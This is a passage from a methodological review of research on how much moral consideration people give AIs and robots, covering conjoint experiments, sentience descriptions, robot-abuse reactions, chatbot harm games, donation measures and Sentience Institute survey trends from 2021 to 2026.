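Real products differ in too many ways at once to show which differences matter. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* separates the effects of these differences with a conjoint experiment, a method from market research. For each of 13 pairs of imaginary "artificial beings", 1,163 US adults chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person's pairs listed seven of 11 possible features. The software set the level of each feature at random, so one being might cooperate with humans "not at all" and the other "to a great extent".

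The result for each feature is an average marginal component effect, the change in how often people choose a being when that feature changes and everything else varies at random. The effect for acting on moral judgments "to a great extent" is .237, so people chose such beings 23.7 percentage points more often than beings that did not act on moral judgments at all. Since people had to choose one being from every pair, the average rate is 50%, and the rates must be about 38% for "not at all", 50% for "somewhat" and 62% for "to a great extent".

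| Feature | Compared with | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | +17.6 |
| Human-like body | No body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | +12.2 |
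| Uses human language to a great extent | Not at all | +11.3 |
| Autonomous to a great extent | Not at all | +10.6 |
| Robot-like body | No body | +6.6 |
| Made for entertainment | Made for companionship | −11.5 |

The remaining two features, intelligence and the complexity of the being's program, had effects of 8 to 9 points. All 11 features mattered, but trying to avoid damage, arguably the best sign on the list that a being can suffer, had only about half the effect of moral judgment. Four of the top five features concern how well the being gets on with people. The researchers suggest that people see AI as a threat and grant it moral consideration on condition that it means well. If so, a question about "robots" partly measures whether the respondent imagines friendly ones.

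These effects are relative. Someone who thinks it would be fine to smash both beings still had to pick one, so the figures don't measure how many people think harming an AI is wrong at all. They are also averages, which can hide large differences between people. Suppose that 30% of participants looked only at moral judgment and the other 70% ignored it. The design gave both beings the same level in a fifth of cases, so the first group would choose a being with strong moral judgment 90% of the time and one with none 10% of the time. Multiplying that 80-point gap by 30% gives an overall effect of 24 points. The effect for "somewhat" would be 12. The observed effects were close to these, at 23.7 and 11.3, but a population in which everyone cared a little about moral judgment could produce the same figures.

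The effects also don't transfer easily to products. If people think of ChatGPT as highly cooperative and fluent in human language, its effects add up to 28.9 points. Spot's add up to 17.2, with 6.6 for a robot-like body and 10.6 for autonomy. ChatGPT should therefore be well ahead, yet people gave Spot the higher patiency score. Perhaps they don't think of ChatGPT as cooperative, or perhaps a photograph of a four-legged machine affects them more than the words "robot-like physical body". Kicking Spot is also easier to imagine than harming a chatbot. But when the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, people mostly talked about the beings rather than particular acts of harm, and nearly half said they chose the ones that seemed more human.

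### One robot, or robots in general

Banks and Bowman found that the PMP has the same six factors whether people rate robots in principle or one robot in context, but that the two kinds of rating measure distinct things. A person can rate both on the same six factors and still score them differently, so their PMP score for robots in general is a poor substitute for their score for a particular robot.

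Meeting a robot in person may even change how people's answers relate to one another. Banks tested whether judgments of a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness go together. They did in her first two studies, but this pattern became unstable when she repeated the second study with a robot that participants met in person. Most scales in this field are based on videos, photographs or descriptions, so their factors may not hold when people meet a robot in person.

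A robot's shape seems to have little effect on how people imagine treating it. Estrella (2024), in *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, describes how Banks collected the stories behind the PMP. Participants watched a video introducing a robot called Ray, which was either mechanical-looking, a humanoid or a spider, and then wrote about how people might treat Ray well or badly. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* compared 36 forms of patiency across these robots and found differences in only two, both related to liberty. People wrote about giving up resources to the robot most often when it was the spider, possibly because they wanted to keep their distance from it, and about designing it to be free most often when it was the humanoid. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two differences out of 36, so neither deserves much weight.

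This is compatible with the large difference between Jennie and Roomba, because a story in which someone kicks the robot counts once, whether the writer thinks the kick is a crime or only slightly rude. The stories show which kinds of treatment come to mind, but they can't show that people would give the robots equal scores.

People can also dislike a robot's appearance and still care about what happens to it. They tend to find robots that look almost human eerie, and in *Anti Robot Speciesism* they felt less comfortable with such robots than with ones they believed to be perfectly humanlike. But *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* concludes that this eeriness strengthens people's urge to protect a robot from abuse. A scale that mixes warmth towards a robot with moral consideration for it could therefore badly mismeasure how much moral consideration people give such robots.

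### Telling people that an AI can feel

Researchers can tell participants what is going on inside a machine instead of changing its body or manners. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In the first, Corion either could or couldn't turn itself on and choose its own goals. In the second, it either felt things, such as intense pleasure at a cool breeze, or felt nothing. The third and fourth combined the two descriptions in all four possible ways.

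In the second experiment, participants rated Corion's sentience at an average of 69 out of 100 when the description said it could feel and 6 when the description said it couldn't. But moral consideration rose by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale about fairness and 0.3 on one about treatment, and the treatment increase just missed statistical significance.

The wording of the items may explain why a 63-point rise in perceived sentience had so little effect. Participants rated *Corion's* sentience, but the moral items were about "robots/AIs" in general, for example whether they deserve respect. Someone who thinks Corion should have full legal protection could reasonably leave those answers unchanged, because one office assistant's ability to feel doesn't mean other machines can feel. The experiments therefore show how far a description of one AI changes attitudes to all of them,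 but not how much consideration people would give Corion. The small effect is not strong evidence that people don't care whether machines can feel.

There was still some effect on the general items, which suggests that people treat one AI as a sample of the whole category. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) studies a similar spillover, in which people judge all AIs for what one of them did, and compares it with holding a criminal's relatives responsible for the crime. If such spillover is common, answers to an item about "AI" may reflect people's views of whichever system was in the news that week.

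Autonomy also raised moral consideration, in the first experiment by about 0.6 points for treatment and 0.5 for fairness. However, these participants had read nothing about Corion's feelings, and autonomy raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points. They may have cared about autonomy itself or taken it as a sign of feeling. The combined experiments help distinguish these explanations because they included an AI described as autonomous but unable to feel. In the largest, with 1,451 people, this AI still received more moral consideration than one with neither capacity. Giving an AI both capacities brought no clear gain over giving it either one alone. Although autonomy raised moral consideration, it also made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments.

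### Two routes to a low score

Suppose a woman rates harming a certain AI at 40, where harming an ordinary human is 100. She may think there is a 40% chance that the AI can suffer, and that its suffering would count as much as a human's. Or she may be sure that it can suffer, but think its suffering counts only 40% as much. In the simplest model, her score is the probability she assigns to the AI's being able to suffer, multiplied by the weight she gives its suffering. Both views produce a score of 40, so researchers can't tell from the score alone which one she holds.

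One study tried to separate the two by asking about both. Researchers had about 400 US adults imagine digital humans, which are exact computer simulations of people's bodies and brains, with the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as anyone else. They also told participants that chimpanzees have the same capacity to suffer as humans. The averages below are on scales where a typical human is 100.

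| | Capacity to suffer | Badness of harming |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 87.3 | 83.9 |
| Digital human | 53.7 | 44.4 |

The badness of harming a chimpanzee was 96% of its rated capacity to suffer. If people had applied the same 96% to digital humans, harming one would have scored about 52. About 32 points of the 39.5-point gap between chimpanzees and digital humans would then come from doubt that digital humans can suffer, and about 7 points from giving their suffering less weight. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it is consistent with the researchers' view that people value digital humans so little mainly because they doubt their sentience.

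Their next step gives weaker support. Some participants had a short conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which argued that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological one. Afterwards the average rating of harm rose from 44 to 57, and that of suffering from 54 to 64. Such a quick change would be surprising if the first answers came from a deep prejudice. But participants saw their earlier ratings again and could change them just after hearing the AI's argument, and the researchers expect that some or much of the change came from a wish to please. They also estimated that the change in perceived sentience accounted for only 0.6 points of the change in harm ratings for digital humans.

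In every study of this kind, people who don't want to give a machine moral consideration can also avoid it by deciding that the machine doesn't feel. Ratings of feeling and moral consideration would then correlate, but the reluctance to give moral consideration would have come first.

### Robots that people can't tell from humans

*Anti Robot Speciesism* offers some evidence of this. In its sixth experiment, 519 people read about robots that were indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally". One group also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines and died early from the damage. This group rated the robots' ability to understand harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 in the group that read nothing more. Its moral concern for the robots was also lower, at 35 compared with 51. People who instead read that the robots eventually wore out and died gave about the same ratings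 as the group that read nothing more, so the mention of death did not cause the lower ratings.

The researchers think that people deny the robots' minds to feel better about using them, as meat-eaters play down the minds of farm animals. That is plausible, but lower ratings of the robots' understanding statistically accounted for only about 4 of the 16 points of lost concern. Some participants may have accepted sending a robot into a radioactive mine because the alternative was sending a person, without changing their view of what the robot understands.

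The other five experiments have less to do with moral consideration than the title suggests, as they mostly asked how comfortable people would be with a robot shop assistant and what qualities it had. In one, participants saw a photograph of a woman working in a pharmacy. Those who believed she was human gave her 8.6 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, while those who believed she was an advanced robot gave her 1.7. This huge difference is in what participants believed about her mind, not in their moral concern for her. The only experiment that measured moral concern had no group rating a human, so none of the six shows that people give a robot less moral weight than a human with the same perceived mind.

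The comparison of 26 entities may not fill that gap, because its estimated penalty for being an AI probably depends on which other entities it included. Its regression predicts a patiency score of 14.8 for an AI that people think has no agency or experience, and 32.5 for any other entity they see that way, a difference of nearly 18 points. Entities like the river probably raise the second figure, since people have reasons to protect rivers that don't apply to software. A rock, which has about as little mind as anything can, scored only 11.7. The estimated penalty also shrinks as perceived mind rises, although no AI in the study came close to the level at which it would disappear.

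### Do respondents believe the description?

*Substratism* interprets low scores as a bias against minds made of silicon and wires, because people grant AIs little moral concern even when told that the AIs are indistinguishable from humans. This argument works only if respondents believe what they are told, and on average they don't. Moments after reading that digital humans had exactly the same capacity to suffer as an ordinary person, people rated it at little more than half that level. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports a similar result from experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined AIs that no one could tell from humans by their behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, they thought these AIs were about as conscious as an ant.

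These participants may not have been rejecting anything in the description. *Anti Robot Speciesism* told people that the robots would look and move exactly like humans and pass as human in long conversations. A reader can accept all of that and still think the robots are not conscious, because passing for human is a matter of behaviour. The description also called the robots mentally indistinguishable from humans, but its examples were all things an observer could see or hear. The Corion descriptions were much more explicit about feeling, which may be why sentience ratings reached 69. But some participants may have been reporting what was true in the story about Corion, as people do when they say that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin, rather than what they thought an AI could be like.

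The digital human study gave participants the same assurance about both beings, but they accepted it far more readily for chimpanzees. This difference could itself be bias, which is a good argument for the substratism reading, but it could also be ordinary caution about an unfamiliar claim. Participants already had good grounds for believing that chimpanzees suffer, such as their close relation to humans and their behaviour when hurt, and nobody has comparable evidence about a simulated brain.

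*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* also reports that perceived consciousness rose most when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories. This doesn't fit a simple bias against silicon, because a mind's history should make no difference to people who care only about what it is made of. Ratings also rose when experts said that the system was conscious, as we would expect if many people are unsure and open to advice. However, Dreksler and colleagues found less than half as much support for protecting AI with subjective experience as for protecting animals. Either some respondents give machine feelings less weight, or they couldn't accept the premise that a machine has any.

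The substratism scale correlates weakly with other prejudices, but that doesn't show whether it measures prejudice or a factual belief that silicon can't feel, since such a belief would also have little to do with prejudices like racism. High scorers put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas, but that doesn't settle the question either, since anyone who thinks AIs feel nothing would do the same.

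To test whether people who fully accept that an AI can suffer still give it less weight than a human, it would be safer to vary the evidence for suffering at random and measure belief and weight for every participant than to analyse only the people who accept it. Those people are probably more sympathetic to AI to begin with, so analysing them alone would understate any bias in the rest of the population.

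Researchers would also need to look beyond the averages. When people rated how bad it is to harm a digital human on a 100-point scale, the average was 44 and the standard deviation was 36, which is far too large for most ratings to have been near the average. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* likewise found that many people gave the most advanced systems very low ratings while many others gave very high ones. Even if two groups give the same low ratings, doubt may explain most of them in one group, while lower moral weight may explain most of them in the other.

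## Choices, donations and behaviour that scores predict

Most of the evidence so far links people's answers on one set of questions to their answers on another. A company that wants to know whether people will abuse its delivery robots, or a campaign looking for people who will pay to protect AI, needs scores that predict what people do. Researchers have studied outcomes ranging from stated intentions to harming a chatbot for money, but the closer the outcome is to real behaviour, the less likely they are to have also measured moral consideration.

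### Intentions and imagined choices

In *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, Nomura and colleagues treat the link between MCRS scores and prosocial intentions as evidence of predictive validity. This evidence is weak because the scale's items overlap with those intentions and because people can say they would be kind without having to act on it.

Other researchers ask people to judge someone else's conduct. Scimex's *Being kind to a robot makes you a good person* reports a survey in which more than 140 people read short stories, and many praised kindness towards robots and condemned cruelty. The readers saw no particular robot and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have imagined different machines. Even a scale that predicted these judgments perfectly might be predicting opinions about character, because people can admire gentleness towards a robot as a good trait whether or not they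 think the robot matters.

The last two studies in *Substratism* tested whether the eight-item scale predicts what people do in dilemmas that force a choice between an AI and a human or an animal. People with higher scores more often put humans and animals before AIs. The animal dilemmas are the better test of the scale, because someone who has just agreed that AIs matter less than humans has nearly said how they would choose between those two, but hasn't committed to ranking AIs below animals.

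O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a mailing-list post on the history of the term "substratism", quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary of the research. According to her, participants imagined exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same thoughts, memories and capacity for pain as the originals. When forced to choose, they would rather save one biological human than roughly 1,000 digital ones, and they made the same choice for pigs.

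This is hard to reconcile with the digital human study described earlier, where people rated the badness of harming a digital human at 44 on average and that of harming a typical human at 100. If people chose by adding up these ratings, someone who answered 44 would protect three digital humans (132) over one biological human (100). Choosing one biological human over 1,000 digital ones would imply a rating below 0.1 for each digital human. The two studies had different participants, and many of the ratings behind the average of 44 could have been zero, but given the standard deviation of 36, at least 60% must have been above zero.

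People probably don't do this arithmetic when they face a dilemma. Some may follow a rule that real people come first, however many are on each side. Others may accept that a digital copy can suffer when they are rating it on a slider, but stop believing it when a human life is at stake. In both cases, a researcher could use the ratings to predict which people are more sympathetic to AI, but would badly misjudge the trade-offs those people will accept.

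### Giving money and reading about a charity

Participants who scored higher on the substratism scale favoured humans and animals over AIs in donation decisions and, according to Hossenfelder, gave less to a charity for the welfare of sentient AI. The scale also predicted whether participants chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

The choice to read about the charity is the most informative outcome in these studies, because it takes a little time and doesn't require people to state a view that matches their earlier answers. Some people presumably click out of curiosity or to find out what the other side thinks. That would weaken the link with the scale, so finding any link counts in the scale's favour. But people who read about a petition may not sign it, and an AI rights charity campaigns for AI in general, including machines that nobody has built yet. These results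 support using the scale to find potential supporters of such a campaign, but they don't show that high scorers treat the chatbot on their phone any differently than other people do.

*Substratism* also reports that scores correlated with interaction with AI. This measure is closer to daily life, but it concerns how much people use AI rather than how they treat it, and someone who rarely uses a chatbot can still be polite to it. The correlation may arise because people who look down on AI avoid it, or because people who use it a lot come to think better of it.

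After answering all the questions about moral consideration in Pauketat and Anthis's 2022 survey, participants could keep a $2 bonus or give any part of it to charity. Two of the five charities, Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, protect animals. The others were the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Participants gave $0.29 on average, so at most 29% of them gave a dollar or more. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* reports correlations with the amount donated, which the table lists with the fairness scores reversed as before. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for a sample of 283.

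| Measure | Correlation with donation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 12-entity MES | .17 | .05 to .28 |
| Fairness towards AI | .15 | .03 to .26 |
| Policy support | .13 | .01 to .24 |
| Worth of future AI's feelings | .12 | .00 to .23 |
| Rights activism | .10 | −.02 to .21 |
| Mind perception, future AI | .09 | −.03 to .20 |
| Worth of current AI's feelings | .06 | −.06 to .18 |
| Mind perception, current AI | −.03 | −.15 to .09 |

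Fairness towards AI correlated at .80 with people's stated willingness to campaign for AI rights, but at only .15 with how much they donated. Those who said they would join the campaigns did not reliably donate more than those who said they wouldn't.

However, the donations had little to do with AI. Participants gave most to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, and the strongest predictor of donations was a diet that restricts animal products. The other three organisations were a poor match too. The Future of Life Institute, for example, works mainly to protect people from dangerous technologies, including AI. A participant who wanted AI systems to have rights had no obvious place to send her money. This may also be why the MES, which had the weakest links with attitudes to AI, came out on top here. Its 12 entities include a chimpanzee, a chicken and a coral reef. (Its lead over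 fairness is far too small to rule out chance.)

Donations by age fit this explanation. Support for policies protecting AI fell steeply with age in this survey, but all four age groups gave about the same amount, between $0.27 and $0.32.

A mismatch of this kind can hide a strong relationship. Suppose that the money given to AI-related causes had a standard deviation of $0.18 and correlated at .40 with fairness towards AI, while the money given to animals did not correlate with fairness. The total had a standard deviation of $0.53, so it would correlate with fairness at .40 × .18 / .53, or .14, which is almost exactly what Pauketat and Anthis found. But the same result could arise if fairness towards AI did not predict AI-related donations at all, as long as people who favoured fairness for AI gave slightly more to animals. The donation data fit both possibilities, so they are not evidence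 for or against the AI scales.

No attitude scale could have predicted donations fully, because whether someone gives away two dollars at the end of a 19-minute survey depends partly on how much they need the money. All 30 demographic and psychological variables in the survey together explained 19% of the variance in donations, or about 9% after adjustment for chance.

### Anger at videos of robot abuse

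Researchers can also record reactions that people don't fully control. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, 201 people each watched one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In the first, a man or woman broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people repeatedly kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people struck, shoved and taunted a humanoid. During the video, software used each participant's webcam to count angry facial expressions that lasted less than a second. Participants then rated how angry and guilty they had felt.

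| Average reaction | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Angry expressions per person | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The two measures of anger agreed about the spider and the two-legged robot but not about the humanoid. People said that the abuse of the humanoid had made them about as angry as others said they were about the two-legged robot, yet their faces showed hardly more anger than the faces of people watching the spider. (Guilt was significantly higher for the two-legged robot than for the spider. The paper describes the humanoid in the same way, but its difference from the spider fell short of the usual 5% threshold.)

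The facial data are weak evidence, because a handful of expressive people could have produced the entire peak for the two-legged robot. The 201 participants averaged 0.16 expressions each, or about 32 in total, and about 27 of those came from people watching that robot. The standard deviation was 0.89, which is very large for such a low average. It implies that the typical expression came from someone who made about five, since (0.89² + 0.16²) / 0.16 is about 5.

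This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that an eerie appearance strengthens the urge to protect a robot. The facial data fit that conclusion, since participants found the two-legged robot the eeriest. The reported anger fits less well, because the humanoid drew just as much anger although participants found it less eerie. The videos also showed different acts. Some viewers thought the spider's legs were being broken to test whether it could still walk, an explanation that is harder to apply to people who laugh as they kick a robot over.

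*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appears to analyse the same 201 people, since the ages, the numbers of men and women and the average anger are identical. The two papers therefore count as one study. The second adds a questionnaire on moral foundations, which the researchers used to calculate a "progressivism" score. The score is higher the more weight someone gives to care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity.

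The study came closest to testing whether a scale predicts reactions when it compared the more and less progressive halves of the sample, and it found little difference. The more progressive half was more willing to stand near the robot and have other physical contact with it (5.97 against 5.46, or about 0.4 standard deviations). That was the only significant difference in the numerical results, which also covered anger and willingness to befriend or confide in the robot. So people's general moral outlook poorly predicted how angry the abuse made them. A questionnaire about robots might have predicted this better, but the researchers didn't report using one to measure moral consideration.

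The participants' written answers show why anger can't replace such a questionnaire. Some felt bad for a robot they firmly believed did not matter. One person thought the treatment of the spider was morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Others were angry at the abuser, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Among less progressive viewers of the two more humanlike robots, around 40% supported some form of legal protection, partly to preserve social order. All of these people could report the same anger and show it equally clearly on their faces, even though only some of them gave the robot any moral consideration.

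### Harming, insulting and switching off machines

In two experiments, participants could choose to harm a chatbot. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 people played a three-round economic game with ChatGPT-4, and in each round they could harm it for a small payment or leave it alone. If they harmed it, it described its pain vividly and at length and pleaded with them to stop. If they refrained, it expressed gratitude and relief. On average, participants chose harm in 1.8 of the three rounds (60%). *Moral Concern for AI* reports a similar game with GPT-4o and 498 US participants, who chose harm in 1.4 rounds on average (47%) and became less willing to do so as the game went on.

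Most people in the first game said that AIs can't really feel or suffer, and those in the second were sceptical too. Based on that belief alone, we would expect them to have taken the money nearly every time. Beliefs may still have made a difference, since comparing averages can't rule out that the few who thought the AI might suffer were especially likely to spare it.

The reason people refrained is also unclear. They may have cared about the AI, or they may have wanted to avoid reading another page of pleading. Some may have worried about looking cruel to the researchers, and others may have found the payment too small. The decline over the rounds suggests that the AI's replies influenced their choices, but a person can find a plea unpleasant without thinking that anyone is making it, just as people look away from a torture scene in a film.

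The second study did find that participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, and that women and older people were less willing. The selfishness result is unsurprising, since players earned the bonus by harming the AI. The psychopathy result suggests that reluctance to harm a chatbot draws on some of the same dispositions as reluctance to harm people. But both scores measure personality, not moral consideration of AI, and someone who scores low on psychopathy could refuse to make the AI scream while giving it no moral consideration.

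The age difference is a reason to doubt that attitude scales predict conduct, since people can oppose a law that bans cruelty to AI without being cruel to it. Older people in Pauketat and Anthis's survey were the least supportive of policies protecting AI. If that holds generally, a company that used policy support to predict which customers would mistreat its chatbot would expect the most trouble from older people, who in the game were more reluctant to harm GPT-4o. The comparison is loose, because the two samples answered different questions, the survey included few older people, and older participants in the game may have needed the bonus less.

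Experiments with physical robots raise a similar problem. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes research in which people struggled to switch off a robot, especially one that begged them not to. The researchers suggested that people often treat machines like people and apply social rules to them "mindlessly". If so, hesitating to switch off a robot may have little to do with considered views about whether it matters, which are what the scales measure. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* cites earlier studies in which people were less willing to turn off a robot that seemed agreeable and intelligent. This fits the conjoint experiment, in which people thought it worse to harm cooperative AIs, but it concerns differences between robots, while a scale has to predict differences between people who face the same robot.

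Abuse is just as ambiguous. Bartneck and Eyssel note that people have spontaneously slapped, kicked, pushed and verbally abused robots. They describe this as negative social behaviour that requires people to attribute some degree of mind to the robot, and they cite the view that the abusers wanted to engage with it socially rather than vandalise it. Mind perception might then predict more insults rather than fewer, because someone who sees a chatbot as just a faulty program has less reason to insult it.

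*Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* came closest to combining a prior measure with a physically present robot. Nomura and colleagues had 25 students in Japan interact with a robot that either did or did not behave in a relational way, then told them about its disposal. Students who expected more rapport with the robot were more inclined to reason about it as having mental states, as a social being and as a moral one. Among those who expected little rapport, the relational behaviour made them more likely to see the robot as a social being. However, the predictor was expected rapport, and the outcome was how students reasoned about the robot, not whether they tried to save it. The sample was also very small. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, and none of the scales' correlations with donations came close to that.

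### How to test whether scores predict conduct

No researchers seem to have given people a scale of moral consideration for machines and then observed how they treated a robot or chatbot. The MES has passed a test of this kind for animals, in which students could write in support of legal rights for a chimpanzee. A similar test for chatbots would take fairly little work, because it could reuse much of the method from the AI Harm Game.

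The researcher would give the scales at least a week before participants met the chatbot, mixed in with unrelated questionnaires. Otherwise people might act to match the answers they had just given. Asking afterwards would be worse, since someone who has taken money to hurt a chatbot has a motive to decide that it can't feel. Participants would rate both "AI" and a short description of the chatbot they would use, and would answer questions about its mind separately. They would also complete measures of selfishness and psychopathy, so the researcher could check whether moral consideration predicts anything that personality does not.

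In the second session, participants would work with the chatbot on an ordinary task. It would make a few planned mistakes, and the researcher would count the participants' insults. Later, participants would choose between two equally quick buttons, one that deletes the chatbot's memory of the conversation and one that preserves it. They would know they could never use the saved copy, so preserving it would bring them no practical benefit. Finally, they would play a version of the harm game.

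The game needs a comparison group to separate concern for the AI from dislike of unpleasant text. Half of the participants could earn the payment by making the chatbot describe its pain, and the other half by opening a passage with the same words, which they know a novelist wrote for a fictional character. The scale predicts squeamishness if high scorers refuse the money equally often in both groups, and something closer to moral consideration if they refuse it mainly to spare the chatbot.

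A single act is a noisy outcome, so the study should include many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15 with one act, a researcher needs about 350 people. Suppose instead that there are ten acts, that each correlates at .15 with the scale, and that they correlate at .20 with one another. The scale's correlation with their sum is then

10 × .15 / √(10 + 90 × .20) = .28

and about 100 people are enough. This works only if the acts really do go together. Insults may not belong in the sum, for the reason that Bartneck and Eyssel give, and the researcher should check before adding them.

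The most useful comparison would test whether people's scores for "AI" predict their behaviour as well as their scores for the chatbot they are using. If so, companies and researchers could rely on the general scales. The experiments with different descriptions make that unlikely, and if the general scores predict less well, a company would have to ask about its own product.

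## National surveys and questions about chatbots in use

Researchers at the Sentience Institute have asked US adults the same AIMS questions in five different years, starting a year before ChatGPT appeared. No other evidence in this field covers as long a period. But most of the moral questions are about sentient AIs, and only about one American in six thinks any exist. Pollsters have also begun to ask about the chatbots people actually use, although people can want a chatbot treated decently for reasons unrelated to the chatbot itself.

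### How AIMS works

Each wave of AIMS has a new sample. For the 2021 wave, the polling company Ipsos filled quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). The researchers then weighted the answers by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the census on age, then on gender and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match at once. A person from a group with too few respondents might count as one and a half people.

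Unequal weights reduce precision. The 1,232 respondents in 2021 provided about as much information as a simple random sample of 942, which gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points for an answer near 50%, compared with 2.8 for an unweighted sample of the same size. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers measured. If people who agree to take surveys are more enthusiastic about technology than others of the same age and education, the results will be biased, and the margin of error will not include that bias.

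The questionnaire covers three kinds of machine:

- Questions about current AIs name the year, for example "those that exist in 2021". They cover whether any such AI is sentient and how far current AIs think and feel.
- Most of the moral statements are about "sentient robots/AIs", which the survey defines as able to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.
- Eleven items ask how much moral concern the respondent should show for particular kinds of AI, without saying whether they are sentient.

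Answers about current AIs may change between 2021 and 2026 partly because respondents should have different machines in mind. The definition of a sentient AI stays the same, so a change in answers about sentient AI is supposed to reflect a change in attitude.

Two of the eleven kinds, "AI personal assistants" and "complex language algorithms", come close to describing a chatbot. An engineer might recognise ChatGPT in the second phrase, but many people who use it every day would not. In 2021, average differences between the eleven kinds accounted for about 5% of the variation in concern. The rest came from differences between people, including disagreement about which kinds matter more.

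### "No opinion" and the indices

Respondents can answer "no opinion" to the agreement items. In 2021, 17% of answers to the statements about how people should treat sentient AIs were "no opinion", compared with 4% of answers about animals.

Pauketat and colleagues leave out "no opinion" answers when they calculate percentages. The 74.91% who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect are therefore a share of the people who had an opinion. If the share of "no opinion" answers to this statement was average, about 62% of the whole sample agreed with it.

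Differences in base and wording can create a false trend. In 2021, 48.25% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle, or about 40% of all respondents. Anthis and colleagues give 36.2% for 2023, but the statements they print lack the word "sentient". The apparent steep fall from 48.25% to 36.2% cannot be read as a change in opinion without checking that the two figures have the same base and wording.

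When the researchers calculate indices, they include people who answered "no opinion". They number the other six answers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and score "no opinion" as 4. They reasoned that dropping these people would make the analyses less precise, and would bias them if people without an opinion differ from the rest. That is a fair reason, but the method treats a person who has never thought about the question as having a view exactly in the middle.

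An index is then the average of several items. The table lists the main ones.

| Index | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 6 | Respect, the moral circle, physical damage, re-programming, torture, and whether AI welfare is among the world's most important issues |
| Activism | 9 | Support for welfare standards, legal rights, research safeguards and certain bans; willingness to join a demonstration |
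| Protection from malevolence | 3 | Protection from sadists and from vindictive punishment; the wrongness of blackmail |
| Caution | 3 | Bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids |
| Moral concern | 11 | Concern for each kind of AI |
| Mind perception | 4 | Emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality in current AIs |
| Perceived threat | 3 | Harm to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations |

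Some items do not belong with the others. The blackmail statement says that it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening to harm robots or AIs they care about. The victim is the person being blackmailed, so someone who gives AI no moral consideration should still agree. In the treatment index, three-quarters of people with an opinion agreed with the item on respect, but only about a quarter thought AI welfare was one of the most important social issues in the world. A respondent could give sentient AIs as much weight as humans and still disagree with the welfare item because she thinks war and hunger are more urgent.

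The mind perception index would not change if people came to see AI as 20 points more analytical and rational but 20 points less emotional and feeling. Pauketat and Anthis's earlier factor analysis separated thinking from feeling, so researchers should report the two halves separately.

### Five waves from 2021 to 2026

Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) gives the dates and sizes of the five samples, each with a margin of error of about 3 points.

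| Wave | When | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November to December | 1,232 |
| 2023 | April to June | 1,169 |
| 2024 | November to December | 1,099 |
| 2025 | November | 1,151 |
| 2026 | November | 1,344 |

Moral consideration for sentient AIs fell between the first wave and the latest one, while belief in the sentience of current AIs hardly moved.

| Answer | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75% | 64% |
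| Support for welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

The margin of error is larger for a change between waves than for a single wave, because both waves' figures could be off. For the items on respect and welfare standards, it is between 4 and 5 points, assuming the later sample needed about as much weighting as the earlier one, so the falls of 11 and 8 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for current sentience are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2.

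Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that mind perception and moral concern rose significantly from 2021 to 2023, the period in which ChatGPT and its rivals appeared. By 2026, according to the Sentience Institute, the share of people who saw emotions and feelings in AI had fallen back to its 2021 level, and people also felt less socially connected to AI. From the 2021 and 2023 waves alone, one might have predicted that people would care more about AI as they used it more.

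The steady 17% to 18% is surprising, since the AIs of 2026 can do far more than those of 2021. Most people may not regard ability as a sign of sentience, or they may have raised their standards as AIs improved, so that fluent conversation no longer impresses them as it might have in 2021.

### Why agreement may have fallen

The fall in agreement with the statement about respect can't simply reflect fewer people believing that today's AIs can feel, because that belief was as common at the end as at the start. In principle, that belief shouldn't affect people's answers, since the statement is about sentient AIs.

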